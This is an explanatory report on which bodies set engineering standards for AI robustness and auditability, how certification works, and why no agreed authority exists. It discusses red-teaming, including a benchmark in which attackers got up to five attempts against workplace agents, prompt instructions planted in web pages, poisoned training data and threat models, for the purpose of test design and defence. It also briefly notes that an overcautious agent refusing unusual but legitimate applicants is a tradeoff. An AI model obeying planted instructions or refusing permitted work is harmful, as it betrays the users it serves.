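# Who should set engineering standards for AI systems, and how they reach developers

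## What an engineering standard is and who can issue one

An engineering standard is a published document that gives requirements, methods or definitions for repeated common use. Standards specify the thread of a bolt, the shape of a USB-C plug and the markup of a web page, so that products from different makers work together. Committees have been writing them for artificial intelligence since about 2017. The entry *standard* (2013) in Electropedia, an online technical vocabulary, defines a standard more strictly, as a document "established by consensus and approved by a recognized body". Many documents that engineers treat as standards don't meet this definition, including some that matter a good deal for AI.

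Nobody has to follow a standard unless a law or a contract makes it binding. In *Role of Standards* (2024), the NTIA, a US Commerce Department agency, distinguishes a standard's requirements, which use "shall", from its guidelines, which use "should" or "may". It seems a company can fail only the requirements. Lawyers use the word "standard" differently, to mean a loose test (drive reasonably) as opposed to a rule (stay under 60 miles an hour). Mueller and Yoo, two legal researchers who favour private standards over regulation, point out in *Taking Standards Seriously* (2025) that engineering standards are much closer to the lawyer's rules. They also separate standards from the many lists of AI principles that governments and companies have endorsed. A principle such as "AI should be robust" gives an engineer almost nothing to act on. A standard is supposed to turn it into something one person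 can build and another can check.

### The main bodies

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is a federation of national standards bodies, such as the British Standards Institution. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) is its counterpart for electrical and electronic technology. The two run a joint committee on AI, SC 42, which was created in 2017, according to ISO. The American National Standards Institute provides the committee's secretariat. The host country expected more than 35 national bodies and over 250 experts at the committee's April 2026 meeting, according to Enterprise Singapore's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026).

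The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) is a United Nations agency that organisations can join without going through a national body. According to Serbia's standards institute, ISS, the ITU's deputy head, Tomas Lamanauskas, told a 2025 summit that the agency had published about 70 AI-related standards and had more than 200 in development.

Europe has three standards bodies that parallel the international ones. CEN corresponds to ISO, CENELEC to the IEC and ETSI roughly to the ITU, according to *Standards at a glance* from Britain's AI Standards Hub. CEN and CENELEC are usually named together as CEN-CENELEC. In May 2023 the European Commission asked them to write standards for the parts of the EU's AI Act that cover high-risk systems.

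The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) is a professional association whose standards arm works worldwide without formal authorisation from any government. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is a government measurement agency. It publishes a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, and since 2002 it has tested the accuracy of commercial facial recognition software and published the results.

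### Robustness and auditability

Robustness is how well a system keeps working when its inputs are unusual, noisy or chosen by an attacker. Auditability is how well an outsider can use records, documents and access to establish what a system did, how its makers built it and whether their claims about it are true.

Suppose a bank uses an AI system to screen loan applications. A robust system still gives sensible answers, or hands the case to a person, when one applicant misplaces a comma in her income, another draws pay from eleven employers, or a recession changes what an ordinary application looks like. If a broker notices that listing one debt as two smaller ones turns refusals into approvals, and starts coaching clients to do it, that is an attack. An attack is a harsher test than noise because the broker looks for the weak spot and then uses it every time.

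If a refused applicant complains, an auditable system lets an outside examiner find the version of the model that scored the application, the data it received and the score it gave. She can also check the bank's claim that the model ignores where people live. A system can easily be auditable without being robust, or robust without being auditable. The bank might keep thorough logs of a system that any broker can fool, or run a system that is hard to fool but makes decisions nobody can reconstruct.

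Standards bodies do not all define terms the same way. *AI governance and standards* (2025), a policy paper from the International Chamber of Commerce (ICC), gives robustness as one example and says it is unclear how much the differences will matter in practice.

### Five kinds of standard

Electropedia has separate 2013 entries for *terminology standard*, *testing standard* and *product standard*. *Types of standards*, from the Estonian standards body EVS, adds process standards. Management-system standards are a fifth kind.

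A terminology standard defines terms, as ISO/IEC 22989 does for AI. The bank and its examiner could use it to start from the same definitions, which would be useful but wouldn't settle any question about the bank's system.

A test-method standard specifies how to measure something, including sampling and the order of tests. The bank can use one to get a result, but not to decide whether that result is good enough. ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024), the parent committee of SC 42, lists ISO/IEC 24029-2, which covers using formal methods (roughly, mathematical proof) to assess the robustness of neural networks. IEEE 3129 covers robustness testing for image recognition services. For generative AI, Singapore proposed a testing standard, ISO/IEC 42119-8, only in April 2026.

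A product standard does that. It specifies what a product must achieve to be fit for its purpose. *Philosophy behind the concept*, CEN's guidance to its own drafters, says that the requirements must apply to the product and never to the parties who make, test or distribute it. For the loan system, a product standard might allow no more than two decisions in a thousand to change when an application contains a typing error. That figure is invented, and there seem to be few real ones for AI. Mueller and Yoo observe that ISO and IEC have so far concentrated on governance, management and basic concepts.

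Process standards describe how to carry out a piece of work. ISO/IEC 5338 covers the processes in an AI system's life cycle, and IEEE 7000 describes a process for addressing ethical concerns during design. Management-system standards cover an organisation's policies, its objectives and the procedures for meeting them. ISO/IEC 42001 is the management-system standard for AI.

The kind of standard matters because a certificate may mean much less than customers suppose. ISO's *Competency or management system based standards* (2021) says that certification to a management system standard covers the management system, not the organisation or its products. If the bank earns a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, the auditors have looked at its procedures for assessing risk, its data documentation and its internal audits. The broker's trick with the split debt may still work, and the certificate would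 remain valid if it did.

ISO/IEC 42001 does partly address the AI system itself. According to the ICC, organisations with high-risk AI must assess each system's impact and put controls on its design and development. A certified bank has therefore probably looked for weaknesses, which is useful, but certification falls far short of showing that the model holds up under attack.

The NTIA notes that a standard can provide a way to measure risk without setting the level at which risk becomes unacceptable, in which case complying with the standard doesn't show that the risk is acceptable. Someone has to set that level, such as how far the loan system's accuracy may differ between ethnic groups before it counts as biased, and the choice is often political. The NTIA believes that standards bodies hesitate to settle such questions, may not be equipped to, and need law or regulation to do it for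 them.

### From a text to a certificate

A standard starts with a committee of experts. At ISO and IEC, the experts join through their national bodies, and a standard usually takes about three years to go from first proposal to publication. The standards body publishes the text and often sells it. The NTIA found that the ISO/IEC and IEEE standards people had cited to it cost over $1,700 in total. Standards bodies periodically review their published standards to decide whether to confirm, revise or withdraw them.

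The next step is conformity assessment, the check on whether a product, process or organisation meets the standard. ISO describes three ways to audit a management system. The bank can audit itself and declare that it conforms, a customer or regulator can audit it, or the bank can bring in an independent firm. For products, the check may be a laboratory test or a regular inspection. ISO's *Conformity assessment* treats these as separate activities with their own standards.

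If an independent firm is satisfied that something meets specified requirements, it may issue a written assurance called a certificate. ISO does not issue certificates and does not let anyone use its logo in connection with certification. A company that advertises itself as "ISO certified" holds a certificate from an independent firm.

Certifiers can themselves be checked through accreditation, usually by the national accreditation body of the country where they issue the certificate, according to ISO's *How to become a certification body*. Governments usually appoint or recognise these bodies. Certifiers can operate without accreditation, and ISO cautions that those that do are not necessarily disreputable. Accreditation bodies evaluate one another, and since 1 January 2026 they have had a single international organisation, which the international weights and measures bureau (BIPM) describes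 in *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated*. For AI, SC 42 agreed only in late 2022 to ballot a project on requirements for the firms that would certify AI management systems.

All of this is optional until someone with leverage asks for it. Legislators can cite a standard as one way to comply with a law. Buyers can write it into their contracts. Outside AI, for example, Rolls-Royce requires its suppliers in Singapore to meet accredited standards for calibration and testing (Fu, 2026, *Speech by Minister-in-charge of Trade Relations Grace Fu*). An insurer could demand a certificate before covering the bank against claims from people it wrongly refused.

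### Where a standards body gets its authority

Anyone can write a document and call it a standard. In the mid-1990s Tim Berners-Lee and several browser developers lost patience with the Internet Engineering Task Force, the body then standardising the web, and founded another, the World Wide Web Consortium. Getting other people to adopt the document as their own is harder.

Formal standards bodies justify their authority mainly by their procedures. The drafting principles in ISO/IEC (2019) include transparency, openness, impartiality and consensus. The reasoning is that a company has little ground for rejecting a standard if it could have joined the committee and had its objections heard. The strength of this argument depends on who takes part, and the NTIA lists the dominance of industry among its reservations about AI standards.

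Governments can also give a standards body official recognition. ISO, IEC and the ITU stand out among international bodies for having it, while the IEEE has become influential without it. General recognition of this kind carries less weight than a law that refers to a particular standard. Under EU law, a harmonised standard is one that European standards bodies wrote at the Commission's request and that the EU has cited in its Official Journal. A company that follows one is presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers. The ICC notes that an ISO or IEEE standard doesn't have this effect unless the European bodies adopt it.

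Markets can also determine which standard prevails. Wi-Fi, which is based on the IEEE standard 802.11, beat Bluetooth for connecting devices to local networks because it had better range and speed. A single firm can also establish a standard without a committee. Mueller and Yoo cite CUDA, the computing platform of the chipmaker Nvidia, which became the de facto standard for training advanced models. They regard this sort of competition as a good way to find the best standard. That is persuasive for Wi-Fi, since the people choosing could notice the difference, but less so for robustness. A loan applicant does not choose the standard the bank follows, and the bank may well prefer the one that is cheapest to meet.

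### Four jobs

Proposals for who should set AI standards often run together tasks that different institutions could perform.

| Job | The question it answers | Who does it now |
|---|---|---|
| Write the standard | What counts as robust or auditable? | ISO and IEC through SC 42; IEEE; CEN-CENELEC |
| Test | Does this system or firm meet it? | The developer itself, customers, certification bodies, laboratories |
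| License the testers | Who is competent to judge? | National accreditation bodies |
| Enforce | What happens to those who fail or refuse? | Regulators and courts; large buyers, through contracts |

Existing bodies divide the jobs differently. ISO writes standards and leaves the other jobs to other organisations. The IEEE writes standards and, through its Standards Association, also runs a certification programme for AI ethics, *IEEE CertifAIEd*, so it has a stake in selling certificates. NIST tests some products and writes voluntary guidance, including its framework.

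In the table, "license" covers two different powers. An accreditation body attests that a tester is competent, but in many fields testers can work without that attestation. A tester would need a government licence to work at all, and the government could revoke it.

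## Why AI developers have no agreed authority to follow

Organisations already do each of these four jobs. But a company that wants to build a robust and auditable AI agent, a system that carries out tasks such as answering email or writing code by itself, has no single document that defines those words in a way its customers, competitors and regulators would all accept. In 2024 the NTIA described the shortage of consensus standards for evaluating AI as a barrier to checking systems properly. It thought the barrier might be highest for foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other companies build products. The accounting firm PwC told the agency that even the word "audit" conveys little without accepted standards, since readers can't tell how much work the auditor did or how much assurance the findings give.

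The lack of an agreed authority has several causes, and some would be much easier to remove than others. A government could pick one of several overlapping documents and reward the companies that follow it, but it couldn't create a good measure of robustness just by ordering one.

### One word, several requirements

The US federal standard for children's car seats runs to more than 18,000 words and even specifies the temperature, between 71 and 82 °C, at which laboratories wash the crash dummies' clothes before a test. Engineers can be that exact because everyone agrees on what a car seat is for. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *What will the role of standards be in AI governance?* (2023) contrasts car seats with the European Commission's request for AI standards. The Commission wanted robust models, but how thoroughly to test a model and which situations to test first depend on what damage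 a failure would do and who would bear it.

Robustness requirements for an AI system depend on its use. A bank that screens loan applications needs decisions that don't change because of a misplaced comma. A hospital that uses the same underlying model to summarise patients' notes needs the dosage to be correct even when the notes are badly typed. A software company needs its coding agent to ignore instructions that a stranger has planted on a web page. These requirements can conflict. An agent that refuses anything unusual will do well against attackers, but it will also refuse a legitimate loan applicant who has eleven employers.

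Auditability also means different things to different people. A refused applicant wants the record of one decision, while a safety regulator may care more about how the developer trained the model. Schiff (2026), in *Strategies for Harmonizing Fragmented AI Ethics Frameworks, Standards, and Regulations*, finds that "transparency" has a similar range of meanings, from telling users that they are dealing with an AI to publishing the origins of the training data.

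Even "risk" has two official meanings. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that ISO 31000, the general risk standard, defines it as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, which includes opportunities. ISO/IEC Guide 51, which deals with safety, defines it by the probability and severity of harm to people. A bank that delays a launch to fix a weakness reduces its risk under Guide 51, but may increase it under ISO 31000 if it loses customers because of the delay.

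Terms that AI developers borrow from other fields can change meaning, as "safety case" has. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a particular setting. Britain's nuclear industry adopted the method in 1965, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind now include it in their safety policies. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) compared research on AI safety cases with the practice of safety engineers. They found that AI researchers mostly ask whether a finished model is safe to release, and answer by testing it for dangerous behaviour. Safety engineers start the safety case at the design stage and keep it up to date until the system goes out of service. In aerospace, according to the paper, a system is safe to deploy because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, and test flights without crashes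 are only part of the case.

Feakins and colleagues judge the AI work by the older field's rules, and they acknowledge that some later AI papers discuss development. Still, two companies could each publish a "safety case" today with quite different kinds of evidence, and a customer who saw only the label would not know that the evidence differed.

The usual remedy is to write a separate standard for each use. This is hard for general-purpose models because their developers don't know most of the uses. Established risk management begins with a statement of what the system is for. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models, often called frontier AI, also have to consider unintended uses. Ziosi and colleagues describe the methods for anticipating misuse as immature, and report that most organisations don't list misuse scenarios systematically.

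### Weak measurement

Even if a committee settled on a definition of robustness for one use, it would still need a way to test for it. Researchers usually test large language models with benchmarks, which are sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. A benchmark has *construct validity* if a high score is good evidence of the property it is meant to measure. A spelling test has poor construct validity as a measure of intelligence, even if the teacher marks it carefully.

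Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, checked how well published benchmarks meet this requirement. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading machine learning and language processing conferences, up to 2024. A keyword search cut these to 2,189, and a language model removed off-topic papers, leaving 522. Then 29 experts read those, kept 445, and answered the same 21 questions about each.

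| What the reviewers looked for | Share |
|---|---|
| Papers that defined what they set out to measure | 78.2% |
| Definitions that were contested, among papers that gave one | 47.8% |
| Papers that gave evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| Papers that used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results | 16.0% |
| Benchmarks made of complete real-world tasks | under 10% |

Benchmarks for alignment, which is roughly whether a model behaves as people want it to, often relied on contested definitions, such as that of "harmlessness". The choice of tasks also caused problems. Some benchmarks reuse questions from AIME, a mathematics exam taken without calculators. The examiners chose numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a good score doesn't predict how well a model will perform with larger numbers.

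These percentages are approximate. When second reviewers checked 46 of the papers, their agreement with the first reviewers averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also excludes the private tests that companies run on their own models, which might be better. But even if the true share of papers with uncertainty estimates were double the reported one, two-thirds of benchmarks would still rank models with no estimate of whether the differences could be luck. A standards committee that wanted to adopt an existing test would have few sound ones to choose from.

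Ziosi and colleagues studied risk management, the wider process that includes testing. They divided it into five stages (planning, identification, analysis, evaluation and mitigation), reviewed the literature on each and listed the unsolved problems for frontier AI. Existing AI standards are of limited help here. ISO/IEC 42001 and ISO/IEC 23894, the guidance on AI risk management, both date from 2023, and Ziosi and colleagues say that these standards mainly address narrow systems built for one kind of task.

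For some problems on the list, scientists don't agree on the answer. For others, AI developers' practices clash with established risk management. For the rest, experts agree on what to do, but organisations don't do it. These differences matter when choosing who should set standards. A committee can reconcile two sets of practices, and a regulator can press companies to do what experts already recommend, but neither can create a scientific consensus.

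The authors offer the list as an illustration and don't claim it is complete. They warn that a stage may have few listed problems because people understand it too poorly to identify them. They left out recording and reporting to keep the project manageable, so the list is less useful for auditability than for robustness.

### What a thousand clean tests can show

If a company tests an agent against 1,000 attacks and the agent resists every one, the true failure rate could still be above zero, though the company might be tempted to report it as zero.

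If the attacks are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that the agent resists all 1,000 is (1 − *p*)^1000. If *p* were 1%, that chance would be about 4 in 100,000, so a clean result would be strong evidence against a rate that high. If *p* were 0.1%, a clean result would occur more than a third of the time. Statisticians conventionally reject any rate that would produce a clean result less than 5% of the time. Solving (1 − *p*)^1000 = 0.05 gives a limit of about 0.3%.

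Under the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on a failure rate is about 3/*n* after *n* independent trials without a failure. Here that is 3/1,000, or 0.3%. The true rate may be far lower, even zero, but the test can't rule out 0.3%. At that rate, about 3,000 of a million attacks of the same kind would succeed. To lower the bound to one in a million, the company would need to run about three million attacks with none succeeding.

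Whether 3,000 successes are tolerable depends on what the agent can do. They might be a nuisance if the agent sorts email into folders, and a disaster if it can move money. The calculation doesn't settle whether the risk is tolerable, but it does show that the company's 1,000 clean tests aren't proof of safety. Judging by the 16% figure in the review of benchmarks, most researchers don't take even this step.

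If a system fails 0.3% of the time, a persistent attacker making independent attempts has an even chance of success after about 230 tries. Real attackers' attempts aren't independent, which makes the risk higher. They look at what went wrong, change their approach and reuse whatever works, as the broker did with the split debts. The rule of three covers only attacks drawn from the same pool as the ones in the test, so it gives no bound on an attack that the testers never thought of.

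*AgentRedBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents connected to workplace software, gave an attacker up to five attempts at each of 215 scenarios, against eight models, and let it revise its approach after a failure. In a small pilot, 15 scenarios went beyond one attempt, and in nine of them the attacker tried a different cover story and a different type of document. In the full test, 1,017 attacks succeeded, about 65% on the first attempt and 82% within two. A test that allowed only one attempt would therefore have missed about a third of the attacks that eventually worked.

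The omission would also have understated some models' vulnerability more than others'. Successful attacks on one model took an average of 1.07 attempts, so a one-attempt test would have detected nearly all of them. On another model the average was 2.41, so the same test would have missed many.

A robustness standard therefore has to include a threat model, a description of the attacker that the system should withstand. It must specify how many attempts the attacker gets, what the attacker knows about the defences, whether the attacker sees why an attempt failed, and which of the agent's tools and data the attacker can reach. Without a threat model, two companies could truthfully advertise that their agents resisted 1,000 attacks, even if one agent had faced the same crude trick in 1,000 wordings and the other had faced a skilled team for a month. The choice of attacker also depends partly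 on values, because defending against a stronger one costs more and may make the agent less useful to legitimate users.

### Too many documents

A developer looking for a standard will find hundreds. Schiff analysed 517 entries in the catalogue of Britain's AI Standards Hub, sorting them by domain, topic, type and issuing body. ISO/IEC, the IEEE and the ITU each account for more than 50. The entries cover fewer than 517 distinct standards because the catalogue lists some versions separately (IEEE 3302 appears three times).

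Schiff describes five challenges. Committees struggle to turn contested ideas such as fairness into technical requirements. Most standards are voluntary, many overlap, and they take too long to update. Companies, campaigners and governments also disagree about what they want. Schiff argues that these challenges make one another worse, so a company with several voluntary standards to choose from can pick the most convenient and advertise that it follows "best practice".

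Overlapping standards can also leave a company unable to choose, which Schiff calls decision paralysis. The IEEE's 7000 series on ethics in AI contains more than a dozen projects, some of which overlap. A company could follow IEEE 7000, IEEE 7010 on well-being, or the whole series, or apply for the IEEE's separate certification, and the IEEE provides no tool for choosing among them. Each standard also refers to others that the company must follow to comply, and those refer to still more. Schiff thinks many organisations probably don't follow all of these references.

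Departments within one company may choose different guidance. Risk managers tend towards NIST's framework and ethics staff towards something like IEEE 7010, while data scientists prefer narrow technical tests. A company short of time may choose whatever is simplest, most popular or most likely to matter in court, but none of those is a good guide to quality.

The total of 517 is weak evidence for these claims. Schiff cites a 2010 study that found more than 250 technical standards in a single laptop, and laptop makers don't seem to be paralyzed. Most of those standards cover different parts of the machine, and the manufacturer knows which applies where. Schiff accepts that some variety in AI standards is useful too, since a hospital and a carmaker have different needs. The IEEE series is better evidence, because there a single body has published overlapping documents without a guide to how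 they fit together. But Schiff bases the argument about paralysis on cases like this one and gives no figures on how companies choose between standards.

Governments have their own reasons to keep the field divided, because the United States, China and the European Union each want to shape the rules that others follow. The Ada Lovelace Institute notes that the election for head of the International Telecommunication Union, which usually attracts little attention, drew a statement from the US president when an American ran against a Russian. The European Union wants international standards so that its companies can sell abroad, but it departs from them when they don't suit European needs. A developer that sells worldwide therefore can't assume that a standard accepted in one market will be of much use in another.

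### Standards take years and models take months

An ISO/IEC standard usually takes three years, which is a long time in AI. The research group METR measures AI progress by *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes 50% of the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, METR's original paper on the method, found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) put the doubling time at about 3.6 months.

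At that pace, the horizon would double ten times in three years, growing about a thousandfold. At the older pace of one doubling every seven months, it would grow about 35-fold. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and by November 2026 public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks. On the usual schedule, a committee that took up a proposal for testing agents in March 2025 would publish in early 2028.

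These figures have wide margins of error. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reported that METR's interval for one model ran from 5 to 66 hours. He also noted that benchmarks favour well-defined tasks with easily checked answers. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, an essay from November 2026, uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that AI handles much shorter tasks in real work than extrapolations from METR's chart imply, and that the gap is widening.

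The argument about standards holds even without the steeper curve. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives estimates for the company's own research work, which is messier than a benchmark. In March 2026, agents succeeded at 23% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and by October they succeeded at 46%. Progress was uneven, with agents managing 79% of the work of monitoring training runs but only 25% of the work of writing code to serve models to users. Still, the success rate on the two-to-four-hour tasks doubled in seven months, and developing a standard takes about five times as long.

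How much a slow standards committee matters depends on what is in the standard. A requirement to record which model version made a decision should stay useful through several generations of models. A list of attacks to test against goes out of date much faster. Testers who wrote one for an agent that handled a single email at a time would not have considered an agent that works alone for a day with access to a company's accounts. Slow committees therefore seem to harm robustness more than auditability.

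Standards committees are slow partly because their authority depends on hearing objections. But Schiff suggests that the experts they need may decide not to take part if they expect years of meetings and a document that is out of date by the time it is published. Europe's standards for the AI Act, which the Ada Lovelace Institute expected in early 2025, have run late.

### The knowledge is inside the companies

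Few people outside the leading developers know enough to write a good test for the newest models. GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, told the NTIA that only a few individuals and organisations had the expertise to audit them. According to the Ada Lovelace Institute, people with the right technical skills usually work in industry. Outsiders who want to join a standards committee face membership fees and application procedures, and they often can't read a draft before they join. According to a federal strategy that the NTIA quotes, the number of standards organisations has also grown faster than the supply of people to staff them, at least in the United States.

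Expertise is of limited use without access to a company's models and records. METR has had more access than almost any other outside group. Four of its researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic in 2026 to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. They concluded that, by one kind of measure, development there was going very roughly twice as fast as in previous years. Under the terms described in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the published report, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether the findings depended on the missing information. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

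Anthropic's reason was that the material could help other developers move faster. That is plausible, and it makes the problem harder than simple secrecy would, because the details that would let an outsider judge the findings are often the ones a competitor would want. METR found some of the removed material hard even to describe without revealing it. Readers could learn METR's conclusions but had to trust METR for much of the reasoning. A standards committee hoping to turn the exercise into a repeatable method would have been in the same position.

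Anthropic has said it will give six METR staff access similar to an employee's, but each company still decides whether to grant such access, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). The magazine contrasts this with the much stricter independence rules for bank examiners. Some critics doubt that METR can act as a check on a company whose cooperation it needs. In late 2026, anyone who wanted to set standards for frontier models had to get much of the necessary knowledge from the companies that would have to follow them.

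### Little reward for following a standard

Adopting a demanding standard requires staff time and documentation and may delay a release, while the benefit to the company is often unclear. Schiff observes that companies are free to adopt only the convenient parts of a voluntary standard. Reputation and pressure from employees have some effect, but in Schiff's view often less than the threat of fines or lawsuits.

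Customers might reward the careful company if they could recognise it, but they usually can't, because a careless competitor can also claim to follow a standard, perhaps an easier one. The careful company then spends more but has to share the credit with that competitor. The investor group Open MIC told the NTIA that without mandatory audit standards, companies have an incentive to convince investors that their AI is responsible without putting in much effort.

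Low adoption also helps explain why no document has become the authority. A developer has more reason to follow a standard that its customers and rivals already use, so each company has reason to wait for the others. When few companies follow a standard and nobody investigates those that break it, researchers can learn little about whether it prevents harm. Without that evidence, other companies have even less reason to pay for compliance.

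### The case for waiting

Some people think it is normal for a young technology to have no agreed authority, and that creating one too soon could do damage. Google DeepMind told the NTIA that baseline definitions are useful, but that their application will vary by country, sector and use, and that they need room to evolve. As a developer, it has an obvious interest in saying so. But Feakins and colleagues, who work at a university and want developers to do more, object to one proposal for turning safety cases into hard standards. In their view, a safety case has to fit a particular system and change with it. A fixed template encourages what safety engineers call "paper safety", where people complete the document without making the system safer.

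The state of benchmarks gives this argument considerable force. If a standards body had picked a published robustness test in 2024, almost half the papers in the literature it was choosing from would have given no evidence that their benchmark measured the right thing. Companies would then have trained their models to pass the chosen test. A bad test does more harm once contracts and laws require it, because it can absorb the effort that would have gone into a better one, and companies that have already paid to comply will resist a change.

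Waiting for a standard to emerge has sometimes worked well. The Ada Lovelace Institute remarks that governments had little reason to step in when Blu-ray and HD DVD competed to become the standard for video discs. But delay in that case mainly hurt people who had bought the losing player, while delay with AI can hurt a loan applicant or a patient who never chose the system. AI is still young in that its methods are changing quickly, but Schiff points out that it has already spread through society on a massive scale, and that the fields that study its safety and fairness may need decades to mature.

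The objection is strongest against pass marks and fixed lists of attacks, which depend on measurements that researchers haven't yet got right. It is much weaker against requirements to keep records, describe the attacker in a test, and report the number of attempts and the uncertainty in the result. A company that had to report "no failures in 1,000 attempts, one attempt per attack, upper bound 0.3%" would not be tied to a bad method, and its customers could see how little the test had covered.

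## Existing candidate standards for robustness and auditability

Developers can choose from many candidate standards, some of them good, but few specify what counts as passing. Most require the developer to choose its own threshold or list of events to log, and to record its reasons. This can help a careful company a lot, but a customer who hears only that the company followed the standard won't know how demanding its choices were.

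### Standards for the organisation

The best-known candidate is ISO/IEC 42001, the management-system standard. NIST's *The International AI Standards Landscape*, a presentation from March 2026, notes that the standard and its companion texts are sometimes seen as the flagship products of SC 42, the ISO/IEC committee on AI. A company that adopts the standard must correct the faults found in its risk assessments and internal audits, but the standard doesn't limit how often a model may fail. An annex offers 38 controls, including one on event logs. The company chooses the controls it needs to address its risks and justifies omitting the others. *Agentic process evidence* (2026), a paper on the records that AI agents produce, describes them as controls that the adopter selects.

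ISO/IEC 42001 became a European standard in April 2026, but EVS (2026) lists no EU law that it supports. CEN-CENELEC wrote a separate quality-management standard, EN 18286, for the AI Act. According to Digital Policy Alert, EN 18286 took effect in October 2026. A company certified under ISO/IEC 42001 can't assume that it meets EN 18286.

Several companion documents give more detail on parts of the management system. ISO/IEC 23894 applies the general risk method of ISO 31000 to AI. ISO/IEC 42005 (2025) explains how to assess a system's effects on people and society, including the effects of foreseeable misuse. Both are only guidance. CEN-CENELEC is preparing a European text on risk, *AI Risk Management* (2026), which went out for comment in May.

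Unlike the other standards, ISO/IEC 42006 (2025) applies to the firms that audit and certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001. It sets requirements for these firms, such as the competence their auditors need, which should make certificates from different firms easier to compare.

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, published in January 2023, groups its recommendations under four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Under "measure", an organisation evaluates its system's security and resilience and documents the results. The framework lets each organisation decide how much risk is tolerable. NIST notes that some standards refer to the framework, but nobody can be "NIST certified" under it.

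Two other ISO/IEC standards from 2023 are closer to an engineer's daily work. ISO/IEC 5338 adapts the usual software development processes to AI and adds others, such as continuous validation after release. ISO/IEC 25059 is a quality model, a structured list of properties that a system might need, with robustness listed under reliability. A buyer could use it to check that a contract covers everything important, but would have to set the numerical targets.

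### Proving robustness or sampling it

The ISO/IEC 24029 series on neural networks comes closest to a standard for testing robustness. Part 1, a technical report from 2021, surveys the available methods. Part 2, from 2023, explains how to select, apply and manage formal methods, according to CEN-CENELEC's *prEN ISO/IEC 24029-2*. Suppose *f* is an image classifier and *x* is a photograph. A formal method might try to prove that

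*f*(*x*′) = *f*(*x*) for every *x*′ with ‖*x*′ − *x*‖ ≤ *ε*.

In words, no change to the photograph of size *ε* or less will change the label. A proof of this covers every image within *ε* of the photograph, including untested ones. It doesn't cover other photographs or changes that *ε* doesn't measure, and proofs get much harder as networks grow. It is also unclear what *ε* should mean for an email, since replacing "now" with "not" alters one letter and can reverse the meaning.

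Part 3 uses statistical tests instead. ISO (2025) circulated a draft of it for comment in December 2025. The developer must describe the conditions in which it intends the system to work, list the disturbances the system should withstand, set a threshold and then test. One method measures the drop in performance:

*D* = performance in normal conditions − performance in unusual conditions.

The system counts as robust if *D* is below the threshold. Another method applies a particular disturbance to many inputs and measures how often the system fails. To test robustness to typing errors, for example, the tester randomly swaps neighbouring letters and checks whether the output changes.

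The draft gives no figure for either threshold. The developer chooses the figures to suit the task and existing good practice, and justifies them in the documentation. One of the draft's examples is a speech recogniser built for German as spoken in Germany and tested on Austrian speakers. If it got 94% of words right for Germans and 88% for Austrians, the drop would be six points. The recogniser would count as robust under a threshold of eight points but not under one of five, and the draft could allow either.

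Setting the threshold first still prevents a company from seeing a six-point drop and then deciding that a seven-point drop is acceptable. However, this safeguard is weakened because a developer that sets no threshold at the outset may set one during development, after measuring baseline performance.

The drop is also a poor measure by itself. With a threshold of five points, a recogniser that falls from 95% to 89% fails, while one that falls from 60% to 58% passes, even though the second is far worse for everyone. A buyer should ask for both scores as well as the difference.

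For targeted tests, the draft also sets no minimum sample size, and it compares the measured failure rate, rather than an upper bound on the true rate, with the threshold. Suppose a developer sets a threshold of 1% and tests 50 inputs on a system whose true failure rate is 2%. A single failure would give a measured rate of 2%, so the system passes only if nothing fails, which has a probability of 0.98^50, or about 36%. The draft does require test data that cover the intended conditions as far as possible, which should discourage tests this small, but using an upper bound would be better.

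Some of the other suggested methods should also be used with care. One treats low entropy (confident predictions) as a sign of robustness, so a model that is confidently wrong would score well. The draft warns that two others are suitable only for comparing models.

It covers attackers only very briefly. The clause on measuring adversarial robustness describes, in two sentences, a test in which the tester alters inputs by up to a fixed maximum and measures how often the system misclassifies them. One suggested technique, the fast gradient sign method, uses the model's gradients to find a small change to the input that sharply increases the model's error. That makes sense for an image classifier whose weights the tester has. The clause doesn't specify how many attempts the attacker gets or what the attacker knows about the defences, so it leaves out most of a threat model.

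The draft is stronger on what happens after release. The developer must regularly collect data from actual use and check the system against the same thresholds, more often where the risk is higher. These checks could reveal how the bank's loan model performs in a recession, if the original test data didn't include one. The draft also recommends retesting a model when a company moves it to different hardware, since a change in numerical precision can make the model less robust.

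### Robustness standards outside the ISO series

Europe has no robustness standard for the AI Act and apparently no public draft of one. CEN-CENELEC originally planned a single document on accuracy and robustness as Part 2 of its AI trustworthiness framework. ISS's *prSRPS EN 18229-2:2025* lists that project with stage dates in January and May 2026. Part 2 now covers transparency, according to StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*. Robustness has moved to Part 5, with a starting date of 4 August 2026 in *AI trustworthiness framework*, a project entry from the German standards institute DIN. The Act's logging duty for high-risk systems starts 16 months later, on 2 December 2027, and the robustness duty is in the same set of requirements. ISO and IEC take about three years to develop a standard.

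ETSI's standard on AI security, EN 304 223, deals with attackers more directly. Its 13 principles cover a system from design to disposal, and it addresses threats such as poisoned training data and instructions hidden in material that a model reads. It requires developers to test security before release. An assessor can check whether they did, but the standard sets no maximum rate of successful attacks.

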